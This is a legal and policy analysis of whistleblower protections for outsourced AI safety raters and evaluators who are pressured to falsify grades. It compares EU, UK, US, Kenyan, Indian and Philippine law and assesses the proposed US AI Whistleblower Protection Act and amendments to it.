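Now suppose a federal agency's contract requires an unsafe rate of no more than 5%, and the developer submits the falsified 4.8% with its invoice. If the agency wouldn't have paid for a model that failed the test, this is a strong False Claims Act case. The Act applies in every state and may protect the rater whether they are the vendor's employee or a freelancer. If the rater refused and warned in writing that the figure would mislead the agency, that would be good evidence of an effort to stop the fraud.

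If the vendor employed the rater to do testing required by that contract, 41 U.S.C. 4712 should also apply. The rater could take the lead's message to the agency's inspector general and would have three years to complain of retaliation. An agreement to arbitrate all disputes couldn't waive these rights. Speaking to a lawyer first would still be sensible, especially before filing a False Claims Act lawsuit, which has to begin in secret so that the government can investigate.

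But the rater may not know that a federal agency is the customer. A rater who objects to 14 false grades without knowing this can't easily show that they were trying to prevent a fraud on the government, and the lead who removed them may not have known about the government contract either. The rater could still report the fraud after learning of it, but that report can't have caused the earlier removal.

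## What protection exists in Europe, the United Kingdom and the countries where much rating work is done?

Raters in the European Union have clearer rights than most American raters. EU law protects both employees of vendors and freelancers when they report a breach of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. British law covers many freelancers, but not people who run their own business. Kenya, India and the Philippines appear to have no general whistleblower law in force for private companies. Raters there mostly depend on ordinary employment law, which can sometimes give more protection than a whistleblower law to a rater who refuses an instruction.

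### Who the EU Whistleblower Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. A worker therefore sues under national law, such as Irish or Portuguese law, which may give more protection than the Directive requires.

Article 4 covers employees, self-employed people, and anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers, so employee status matters much less than in the United States. It also covers former workers and people who learned of a breach while applying for a job. The breach can be at another organisation the person had contact with through work, so a vendor's rater can report the developer.

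The protection also covers organisations that the reporting person works for. If an employee of a third-party evaluator told a regulator that a developer had falsified its results, the developer could not lawfully punish the evaluator by cancelling its contract. It is less clear whether the developer could refuse to offer the next contract, though the Directive's list of forbidden retaliation includes "loss of business".

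### When a worker may go to an authority or the press

A worker can report inside the company first or go straight to an official authority, though EU member states must encourage internal reporting where it would be effective and the worker sees no risk of retaliation.

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel for their own workers, and may open it to freelancers and suppliers' staff. A developer can therefore lawfully refuse a report from a vendor's rater, who would then have to use the vendor's channel or report to an authority. Whoever runs the internal channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Authorities have similar deadlines, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases.

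The rules for going public are stricter. The worker must normally have reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and received no appropriate response in time. Article 15 requires this external report, although Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, describe either an internal or an external report as enough. A rater who complains only to the vendor, waits three months and then calls a newspaper could lose protection.

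A worker can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public. This might cover a chatbot that is already encouraging users to kill themselves, but it would be harder to apply to a changed grade on a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. They can also do so if an authority is unlikely to act effectively or if reporting to it would risk retaliation, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

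### The burden of proof and secrecy agreements

A worker who goes to court has to show that they made a report and later suffered harm, such as losing a project. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it has to prove that they had "duly justified grounds" for it.

This is a big advantage for raters, but it creates some risk for honest vendors. In the earlier illustration, the five raters who lost access for ordinary reasons soon after complaining would all start with the presumption in their favour. A vendor could rebut it with dated records of why it removed them, but without such records it might lose a case despite having done nothing wrong.

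A report doesn't violate a secrecy agreement if the worker reasonably believed the report was necessary to reveal a breach. Workers aren't liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking. A rater who copies the lead's message and the 14 transcripts therefore has a strong claim to protection, while one who copies the whole project may have taken more than was necessary. An employer can't remove any of these rights through a contract or an arbitration clause.

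### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection, public health and data protection. The worker needs only reasonable grounds for the report, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a law counts as a breach even if it technically complies. But a sincere belief that a model is dangerous isn't enough if no EU law in the listed areas applies.

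The Directive also doesn't protect workers who refuse an instruction without reporting it. Article 5 defines retaliation as a response to a report or public disclosure, so a rater who quietly declines to change grades and loses the project isn't covered. Explaining the refusal in writing would help, but the Directive requires workers to use proper channels, and a message to a team lead might not qualify in every country. The rater could send the same message to the vendor's official reporting channel.

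The European Union lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. People who report anonymously are still protected if the company later identifies them. Koivula and Koch write that every member state had adopted a whistleblower protection law by July 2025, but that a 2024 European Commission report found several of those laws deficient, including in their protection against retaliation.

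### What changed on 2 August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, has applied the Directive to reports of AI Act infringements. Before that date, a worker who reported an infringement was protected only if the same conduct also fell under another area listed in the Directive. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers postponed many of the Act's other rules in summer 2026 but did not change the date for Article 87.

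The postponement still affects what a worker can report. The main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, poor testing of such a system might not breach the Act.

The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind the large chatbots, began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether workers can report risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

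The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. In the example case, the developer would clearly break this rule if the Commission requested the test results and the developer knowingly sent the falsified 4.8%. If the false figure stayed in an internal file, a rater would find it harder to identify which rule the developer had broken.

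### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, launched a reporting website for insiders in late November 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had recommended a dedicated channel. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

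According to Pingen (2026), *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and states within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The tool is for people "professionally connected" to a developer. Pingen counts contractors among these people, and AIWI also counts suppliers. The Commission's explanation, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), lists employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members, but doesn't mention a vendor's staff. Raters who work for a vendor are surely connected to the developer in the ordinary sense, and the Commission probably didn't mean to exclude them. Raters who meet the Directive's conditions have the same protection when they report to an EU body as when they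 report to a national authority.

Any person or organisation can also use a separate complaints form, but only for AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* says complaints will be kept confidential and can be passed to a national authority if the sender consents. For a rater with evidence about a model, the whistleblower tool is the better choice.

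### What the Code of Practice promises contractors

Developers can use a voluntary code to show they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. Measure 8.3, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including telling "workers" about the company's whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find.

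According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter also includes a commitment not to retaliate against employees who take concerns about systemic risk to oversight authorities. The word "workers" could cover a vendor's raters, but the measure doesn't mention contractors, and a developer could reasonably read it as applying only to its own staff. Since these are examples in a voluntary code, a rater would do better to rely on the Directive.

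### The example case for a vendor's employee in Dublin

Dublin is a realistic setting because many American technology companies run their European business from there, and Covalen, which handled the Cannes project for Meta, is Irish. Suppose the vendor's employee tells the team lead in writing that changing the 14 grades would hide dangerous answers about suicide, and loses access two days later.

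Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act is broader than the Directive. It covers dangers to anyone's health or safety as well as breaches of legal obligations, so the rater doesn't need to identify an article of the AI Act that the developer has broken. The rater can also make the disclosure to the employer. The Act excludes wrongdoing that it is the worker's or employer's job to detect, unless the employer took part in it, so a routine "unsafe" grade is probably not a protected disclosure. But here the vendor's own lead gave the order, so the exclusion shouldn't apply.

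The vendor would have to justify the removal. If the vendor cited the rater's 95% score on gold questions, the rater could ask whether colleagues with the same score had kept their work. If the developer had demanded the removal because of the report, Irish law would also let the rater sue the developer for causing the harm, even though the developer never employed them.

The rater could also report to the AI Office if the test seemed to matter under the AI Act. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not named an official recipient for AI complaints, but the Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepted reports. An employee who had only refused, without explaining why, would have a much weaker whistleblowing claim.

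### Who counts as a worker in the United Kingdom

British whistleblowing law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects "workers". These include employees and also people who agree to do work personally for someone who is not a client or customer of their own business. Judges look at how the work is done as well as what the contract says. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were workers even though their contracts described them as independent.

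For whistleblowing only, section 43K further extends the definition of "worker" to many agency workers whose terms are set mainly by the agency, the firm they are supplied to, or both. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that two organisations could each have enough influence over the terms to count as the employer. A rater supplied through a staffing agency could therefore have a claim against the vendor as well as the agency.

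It is unclear whether the developer could also count. The developer may write the grading guidelines and set the time targets, but it would argue that it bought a grading service and that nobody supplied it with workers.

People who work from home can also qualify under section 43K, even if their contract lets them send a substitute, a term that companies sometimes use to argue that someone isn't a worker. But a specialist who negotiates their own fees, advertises to several clients and runs a genuine business will probably have no protection. The Act doesn't protect organisations either. An employee of a London evaluation firm has rights against the firm, but the firm can't use the Act against a developer that stops inviting it to evaluate models.

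### What a British worker can report, and to whom

A qualifying disclosure is information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or certain other wrongs. The wrong or danger may occur abroad. Because a danger to health or safety qualifies, a rater could report that a vendor was hiding a chatbot's harmful answers without knowing which law this broke. A specific statement such as "you told me to mark 14 answers safe without checking them" would be much better than "your testing is a disgrace", which would probably contain too little information.

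The worker can report a problem to the employer, or to another organisation if the problem is mainly that organisation's conduct or legal responsibility. A rater could therefore sometimes write directly to the developer, regardless of the developer's hotline policy. Workers can also consult a lawyer or go to a "prescribed person", a recipient that the government has listed for a particular subject.

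No body, including the government's AI Security Institute, appears to be listed for AI safety as such. A rater could go to the Information Commissioner about personal data or the Competition and Markets Authority about consumers being misled, but must reasonably believe that the problem falls within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true. Going to a journalist involves more conditions. It must be reasonable and not for personal gain, and there must normally be a further reason, such as an earlier report to the employer or a reasonable fear of retaliation. These conditions are looser for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

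Section 43J voids any part of an agreement between a worker and employer that would prevent a protected disclosure, so the lifetime ban on criticism in some Google DeepMind contracts could not have blocked such a disclosure. But the section may not cover a separate secrecy agreement between a rater and the developer, because the developer might not legally be the rater's employer. The EU rule protects raters better because it covers any restriction on disclosure, whoever wrote it.

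The Employment Rights Act 2025 made only modest changes to whistleblowing protections. Since April 2026, the law has expressly listed sexual harassment as something a worker can report. The Act also extends the time limit for most tribunal claims from three months to six, but the government planned this for October 2026 at the earliest. It is safer to assume the limit is three months until a lawyer confirms otherwise. Neither change protects the genuinely self-employed.

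### The example case for a self-employed rater in London

If a freelance rater in London were told to change 14 grades, objected in writing and lost access, the vendor would probably argue first that the rater isn't a worker. The rater would answer that the vendor fixed the pay, supplied the guidelines, timed each task and could end the work at any moment. That is a good argument, and being registered for tax as self-employed wouldn't defeat it.

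If the tribunal agreed, the rater would have to show that the message was a protected disclosure. The vendor would then have to explain why it ended the work, and would lose if the message had materially influenced the decision. This test is easier for the rater to meet than the Texas "sole reason" rule. Compensation is uncapped, but a rater who worked six hours a week might not recover enough to pay for a lawyer.

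A rater who refused silently would have made no disclosure and so would have no whistleblowing claim. If the tribunal decided that the rater was running a business, the rater would have no claim under the Act, even with a perfect written report.

### Kenya, India and the Philippines

Vendors hire raters and other data workers in many lower-wage countries. Kenya, India and the Philippines all have large outsourcing industries and many English speakers. None of the three appears to have a whistleblower law that would protect an ordinary private-sector rater who reports a falsified safety grade.

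| Country | General whistleblower law | Other protection for employees | Claims against the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Apparently none in force; anti-bribery and corruption laws protect some informants | The employer must prove a fair reason for dismissal | Courts have let moderators sue Meta, but liability is undecided |
| India | A 2014 Act on complaints about public servants, which the government had not brought into force a decade later | Labour law forbids victimisation; listed companies and some others need a complaints channel | The client may have to cover contract workers' unpaid wages |
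| Philippines | None; Congress has considered several bills | The employer must prove a just or authorised cause | The client can share liability for a contractor's labour-law violations |

Ordinary dismissal law may help a rater who refuses to falsify grades. Under Kenya's Employment Act, an employee commits gross misconduct by disobeying a "lawful and proper command", and Philippine law similarly allows dismissal for wilfully disobeying lawful orders. A rater could argue that an order to falsify grades is neither lawful nor proper. Unlike under the EU Directive, they wouldn't need to have reported the order to anyone.

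These rules mainly protect employees, so a freelancer on a rating platform would first have to show that they are an employee. The Indian and Philippine rules on clients are also easier to apply to a local factory or bank than to a developer in California with no local office. Neither country has a well-known case in which a rater used these rules against a foreign AI company.

### Daniel Motaung and the Kenyan content moderators

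Kenya has litigation on whether outsourced workers can sue the client company. Daniel Motaung, a South African content moderator, reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for the vendor Sama. His working arrangement was similar to a rater's, and TIME reported in 2023 that Sama had also labelled toxic text for OpenAI.

Motaung sued Sama, Meta and Meta's Irish subsidiary in Kenya's labour court in 2022. Global Voices' *Lawsuit against Meta in Kenya paves the way for African countries* (2023) describes claims of exploitation and psychological injury from violent material, and reports that the court let the case proceed. According to Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*, Motaung alleges that he lost his job for trying to form a union.

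In March 2023, 185 other moderators brought a second case after Sama dismissed them. They allege that Meta and Sama started the redundancy programme in retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, as The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports. They also allege that Majorel, the firm that took over the work, blacklisted them. Meta replied that the dismissals were lawful, that it was a foreign company with no operations in Kenya, and that it did not employ the moderators.

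Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal upheld an earlier ruling that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against Meta. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the moderators' demand at $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each. No court has endorsed that amount.

After the appeal decision, a foreign client can no longer assume that hiring through a vendor will keep it out of a Kenyan court. The decision doesn't establish that Meta was the moderators' employer or retaliated against anyone. A labour court judge treated Meta as their principal employer at an interim stage in June 2023, which favours the moderators, but no final judgment on liability appears to be public.

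A bill in Kenya's Senate in late 2024 proposed changing the rule so that outsourcing firms, and not their clients, would be answerable for such claims. It is unclear whether the proposal has become law. Supporters could reasonably say that it would attract jobs to Kenya, but raters would no longer be able to sue the client, which has the most money and the most influence over their work.

### The example case for a vendor's employee in Nairobi

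Suppose a vendor's employee in Nairobi refuses to change the 14 grades, and the vendor dismisses them for disobedience. The vendor would have to prove its reason for the dismissal, and the rater could argue that the order was improper. A court could award the rater up to 12 months' pay. If the rater had made a formal complaint against the vendor, the Employment Act would also forbid the vendor from dismissing them for it, unless the complaint was irresponsible and baseless.

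The vendor would have a better defence if it ended the whole project and made everyone on it redundant. The rater would then have to argue, like the 185 moderators, that the redundancy was a pretext. This would be easier to argue if the same work soon moved to another vendor, although the developer might have moved it to save money.

The rater could also sue the developer. The Meta decision would help get the case heard, but Meta was closely involved with its Nairobi moderators for years. A developer that bought 1,000 grades through two intermediaries could argue that its connection with Kenya was much weaker.

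### When worker, vendor and developer are in different countries

An employee's protection usually depends mainly on the country where they normally work. Under Rome I, an EU regulation that the UK has kept, a contract can specify another country's law, but the employee keeps the mandatory protections of the law that would otherwise apply, usually that of the place of work. An employee in Dublin therefore keeps Irish protection even if the contract specifies California law. The British Act also applies whichever law governs the contract, provided the work has a strong enough connection with Great Britain.

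This rule doesn't cover the genuinely self-employed, so a freelancer in Lisbon whose contract specifies California law has a less certain claim. The EU Directive bars agreements that waive its protections, but courts haven't clearly settled whether choosing a foreign law counts as a waiver. The *Ingmar* case (2000) favours the freelancer. The EU's top court held that an EU directive on commercial agents protected a British sales agent, even though the agent's contract with a California company specified California law. Judges could extend that reasoning to whistleblowers, though the directive on commercial agents has a different purpose.

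The reach of EU protection beyond Europe is also unsettled. Koivula and Koch think it depends on the worker's contract, so someone in Nairobi would be protected with an Irish employment contract but not with a Kenyan one. This is an interpretation, because the Directive has no article on its geographical reach. The AI Office doesn't appear to exclude reports from abroad. It could use a Nairobi rater's evidence to fine a developer, but it couldn't make a Kenyan vendor reinstate the rater.

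US law gives a rater in Nairobi little more protection. US courts have generally refused to apply the anti-retaliation rules in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank to people who work abroad. The SEC can still pay foreigners for useful tips about securities fraud.

Even if a rater wins a lawsuit, the judgment can be hard to enforce. If a Kenyan court ordered a developer with no assets in Kenya to pay damages, the rater would have to ask a court elsewhere, such as in California, to recognise the judgment. American courts often enforce foreign awards of money but are much less likely to enforce an order to reinstate a worker.

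## Which changes would close the gaps, and what are the objections?

Congress could close several of the gaps by passing the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but the bill would need amendments to help many raters. As introduced, it protects freelancers who report a problem, but not workers who only refuse to change a grade. It also probably gives a vendor's employee no claim against a developer that has them removed. Even under a better whistleblower law, most of the evidence would remain in company files, so requiring companies to keep original grades could matter just as much.

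### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would bar employers from dismissing, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing a "covered individual" for a protected report. The term includes current and former employees and independent contractors, so a freelance rater wouldn't first have to prove that they are legally an employee.

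A whistleblower's report can concern a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the Act's text is a little stricter, because a mistaken belief must also be reasonable.

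In the example case, if the 14 answers were about suicide, relabelling them as safe would look like a failure to respond to a danger to public health. The rater wouldn't need to show a risk of more than 50 casualties, which California's SB 53 would require. If the answers were only crude jokes, the rater would have to point to a federal law, such as the ban on deceptive advertising.

The bill covers workers' reports to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at their employer who can investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists.

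Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would have to complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The deadline to complain would probably be 90 days, half the time that Sarbanes-Oxley allows, because the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law with that limit. The bill sets much longer limits for the later lawsuit but no separate one for the complaint.

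No contract can waive these rights, and a company can't make a worker go through arbitration first. This would help a rater who accepted an arbitration clause when joining a platform.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. The Senate sent it to its labour committee, and congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records that the House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

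### Vendors' employees and people who only refuse

The bill defines an employer as anyone who pays the worker for work provided to them. A vendor's employee is therefore protected against the vendor but probably not against the developer. That employee could argue that the developer is also "an employer" because it pays its own staff, and that the ban on retaliation is not expressly limited to an employer's own workers. The Supreme Court read similar wording broadly in *Lawson*, but the more natural reading is that the employer must be the firm that pays the worker in question.

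Agency workers have a worse problem because the bill protects internal reports only to people at the employer. The staffing agency pays these workers, but their team lead works for the vendor. If a rater told the team lead that a batch of grades looked falsified, that report might not be protected. The same rule would exclude a report to the developer's hotline.

The bill does not protect refusal. A rater who silently refused to change the 14 grades would have no claim, but one who told a supervisor at their own employer why the change was illegal or dangerous would probably have one.

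### The July 2026 amendments

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, support the bill but want to widen it. Their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), proposes covering anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It also proposes applying the retaliation ban to any organisation whose contract lets it influence that person's work for the developer.

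Gitau and colleagues wrote this mainly for staff of third-party evaluators, who may have no contract with the developer and receive no money from it. It could also help raters, but a rater who grades answers from a chatbot already on sale isn't using a non-public system and would have to argue that the grading guidelines or results count as safety information.

The proposed refusal protection covers a worker who reasonably believes that an instruction would require them to break a federal law or an AI-related state law. This is more generous than California's rule, which protects a refusal only if the instruction was actually illegal. But a rater would still be protected only for reporting a dangerous answer that broke no law, and not for refusing a lawful instruction to hide it. Congress could close this gap by applying the list of reportable problems to refusals too.

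Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone who lawfully helps another covered person make a report or pursue a complaint. The current bill protects people who assist an official investigation, but it does not clearly protect a colleague who confirms, before any investigation starts, that they received the same instruction. That colleague's account would be valuable to a rater who has lost access to the records.

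Finally, they propose civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. The maximum per violation would be $200 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion and $50,000 for a vendor with revenue of $5 million. A developer that had a vendor's rater removed would face the larger penalty only if Congress also widened the definition of an employer.

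The table assumes that the worker reports a problem the bill covers.

| Situation | Bill as introduced | With the proposed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| A freelancer complains to the vendor that pays them | Protected | Protected |
| An agency worker complains to the vendor's team lead | Doubtful | Probably protected |
| A vendor's employee uses the developer's hotline | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
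| A rater refuses without giving a reason | Not protected | Protected if they reasonably believe the instruction is illegal |
| A developer has an evaluator's employee taken off a test after a report to a regulator | Probably no claim against the developer | Probably protected |
| A rater goes to a newspaper | Not protected | Sometimes, for example after other channels have failed |

The amendments would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues argue that a worker would otherwise have to prove both the danger and the company's poor response. This argument somewhat overstates the problem, since a reasonable belief is enough. But raters seldom know what a developer did after receiving their grades, so they could find it hard to form even a reasonable belief about its response.

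### A ban on improper influence

Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a public company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading its outside auditor in order to make the company's accounts materially misleading. A similar law could bar anyone at a developer or vendor from pressuring an evaluator to produce a misleading safety result.

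The main advantage of an influence ban is that it would apply even if the evaluator gave in. Whistleblower laws help people who report or refuse, but a rater on $15 an hour may just change the 14 grades and keep the job. The manager who gave the order could still face a penalty under the ban. The law that Congress passed after the Boeing crashes works this way for aircraft certification.

A law that copied section 303 too closely would leave out raters, because section 303 protects outside auditors and raters are more like the bookkeepers who prepare the figures. An AI version would need to name raters and cover results that a company uses for its own launch decision, since internal safety tests have no obvious equivalent to published accounts.

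An influence ban wouldn't stop a manager who sincerely believed the raters were too strict from having only their "unsafe" grades reviewed. It also wouldn't stop a developer from giving an evaluator four days for a test that needs twenty, unless someone could show that the developer meant to mislead. Nor would a dismissed rater get their job back under the ban. The SEC enforces section 303 in civil cases, so an AI version would need an agency that could demand grading records.

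### Original grades and a log of every change

A rule would address the shortage of evidence if it required keeping the original grades and logging who changed each one, when, why and under which version of the guidelines.

The log should also include reviews that left a grade unchanged. An investigator could then see that an expert had checked all 62 flagged responses and none of the 938 passes, which would explain how an honest review produced a rate that was too low.

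The vendor could make later tampering easy to detect by sending an outside auditor a cryptographic hash of the log each night, a short code computed from the log that changes if anyone edits it. The auditor wouldn't need to see the responses unless there was a dispute.

Logging changes to grades can't reveal pressure that affects the first grade. If a rater marks a dangerous answer safe because of a three-minute deadline or a faulty gold question, there is no change to record. A dishonest manager who knew about the log could tell raters to be lenient from the start. The duty to log would also achieve little if only the developer could read the log. A regulator or auditor would need access, and there would need to be limits on how long companies keep sensitive conversations and raters' names.

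### A reporting channel that bypasses the vendor

OpenAI generally asks contract workers to report misconduct to their own employer first, even when a team lead there ordered it. Developers could voluntarily drop this step and let workers report directly to them. But a rater who doesn't know whose model they are grading can't use the developer's hotline, and the hotline is a poor choice if the pressure came from the developer.

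A government office could avoid both problems. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law set up a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office. The current bill does not set one up. Each rating project could have a code number that the rater can see and the office can match to a developer. The rater could then report without knowing the developer's name.

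A direct channel would let workers report a complaint without going through the person it accuses, but it wouldn't prevent retaliation or give the office receiving the complaint power to inspect anything. Workers would also need a law that protected reports made through the channel. Under the bill as introduced, a government office could receive protected reports, but a developer's hotline probably couldn't if the worker was employed by a vendor.

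### Trade secrets and dangerous information

The most serious objection to wider protection is that it could help people steal or publish information that should stay secret. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Public reports of dangerous capabilities could also help someone reproduce them. The objection is stronger for raters, because there are thousands of them, many work from home, and some see a model's answers about weapons before the developer has fixed them.

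The bill mostly avoids this by protecting only lawful acts and only reports to a limited set of recipients. But those recipients include any member of Congress, and a congressional office may be a bad place to send instructions for making a pathogen. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could protect reports of danger only when they go to a secure government office. It would be sensible to apply that limit only to the transcripts themselves, so that a worker could still tell Congress that someone had changed the grades.

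The amendments would also protect some disclosures to the public, excluding only classified information. Dangerous answers from a private company's chatbot usually aren't classified, so if Congress accepts this change, it should also exclude technical details that would help someone cause serious harm.

The existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports of a suspected violation of law. A rater who revealed a trade secret while reporting a danger that broke no law might not be protected, and the company could argue that the report wasn't a "lawful act" under the bill. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports to the government about such dangers.

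### Mistaken reports

Raters see only part of a project, so many of their suspicions will be wrong. Suppose 1,000 raters notice that someone has changed their grades, but only 10 of the changes were falsification. If those 10 raters and a tenth of the other 990 report the changes, an agency will receive 109 reports, about 9% of them correct. Investigators could spend most of their time on honest corrections, and innocent managers would come under suspicion.

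But protecting a worker's job doesn't require assuming the report is true. With a proper log, an investigator could resolve many of these complaints in minutes. And if the law protected only workers who turned out to be right, the 10 with good cases would have to risk their jobs without seeing the records that could confirm their reports. The objection is much stronger against public disclosure, since a newspaper story can damage a company before anyone checks the log.

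### Protecting careless workers

A rater who expects to lose a project for poor work could file a complaint and then call the removal retaliation. Vendors do need to quickly remove people who cheat or grade at random. The bill borrows a procedure with the same burden of proof as SB 53, so the vendor would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed the worker anyway.

A vendor with dated scores and a consistent standard should usually be able to do that. The amendments would make it harder by copying a California rule that presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of a report. At a vendor that removes 10% of its raters each month for ordinary reasons, about 27% of raters would lose access within three months. If 50 raters had complained, roughly 14 would start with the presumption in their favour even if the vendor had never retaliated.

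The vendor could rebut each claim, but 14 disputes are expensive. The presumption makes more sense for salaried researchers, who rarely lose their jobs by chance in any three months. For raters, Congress could use a shorter period or exclude removals the vendor had decided on before the rater's report.

### Costs for small vendors

PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill's likely burdens as including the loss of arbitration and higher legal and compliance costs, particularly for smaller firms. A typical rater might win $17,400 in double pay for 20 weeks out of work, but the legal fees could easily be several times that amount and might ruin a staffing agency that had only done what its client asked.

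Record-keeping should be much cheaper. If reviewers on a project with 100,000 grades changed 5% of them and spent one minute writing the reason for each change, the work would take about 83 hours. At $30 an hour, it would cost $2,500, or 2.5 cents per grade, plus the software. Developers that train frontier models can afford to pay their vendors for this.

Making the developer liable when it demands a removal would also take some of the burden off small firms. Developers might still respond by moving the work abroad, where an American whistleblower law would probably not protect the raters. Congress could reduce that incentive by requiring developers to keep grading logs wherever the raters live, though the workers would still depend on local law.

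### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents can fairly say that no confirmed case has emerged of a worker being ordered to change a safety grade, and that several laws already apply, including California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the False Claims Act. Major developers also have policies against retaliation. It might be better to enforce these protections than for Congress to write a new law for a problem of unknown size.

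This is a good argument against some of the harsher proposals, such as the prison terms of up to five years that Gitau and colleagues suggest for certain retaliation, but it is less convincing against basic protection. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a worker whose tests show that users can easily get bioweapons help from a model, which the company releases anyway. If the release is legal, California's general law doesn't protect the worker who reports it.

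In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point to the 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who made the same complaint in 2024. The employees feared risks that weren't yet illegal. They were prominent and well paid, while a rater with the same concern would have less money and probably a weaker contract.

### Federal plans to displace state AI laws

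Congress could also remove some of the state protections. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override.

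Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft bill would require developers to "maintain whistleblower protections". It is unclear whether these protections would cover contractors, or whether SB 53's protections would remain in force.

In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. After safety advocates objected, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Whether the draft meets that standard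 is disputed. Hashim considers it much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft could help third-party evaluators by requiring them to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI's sample terms for testers allow disclosures that the law requires, so the secrecy clause would not block a report made under this duty, as it would a report that the law merely permitted. But falsified grades about suicide would not normally meet the draft's threshold of imminent catastrophic risk.

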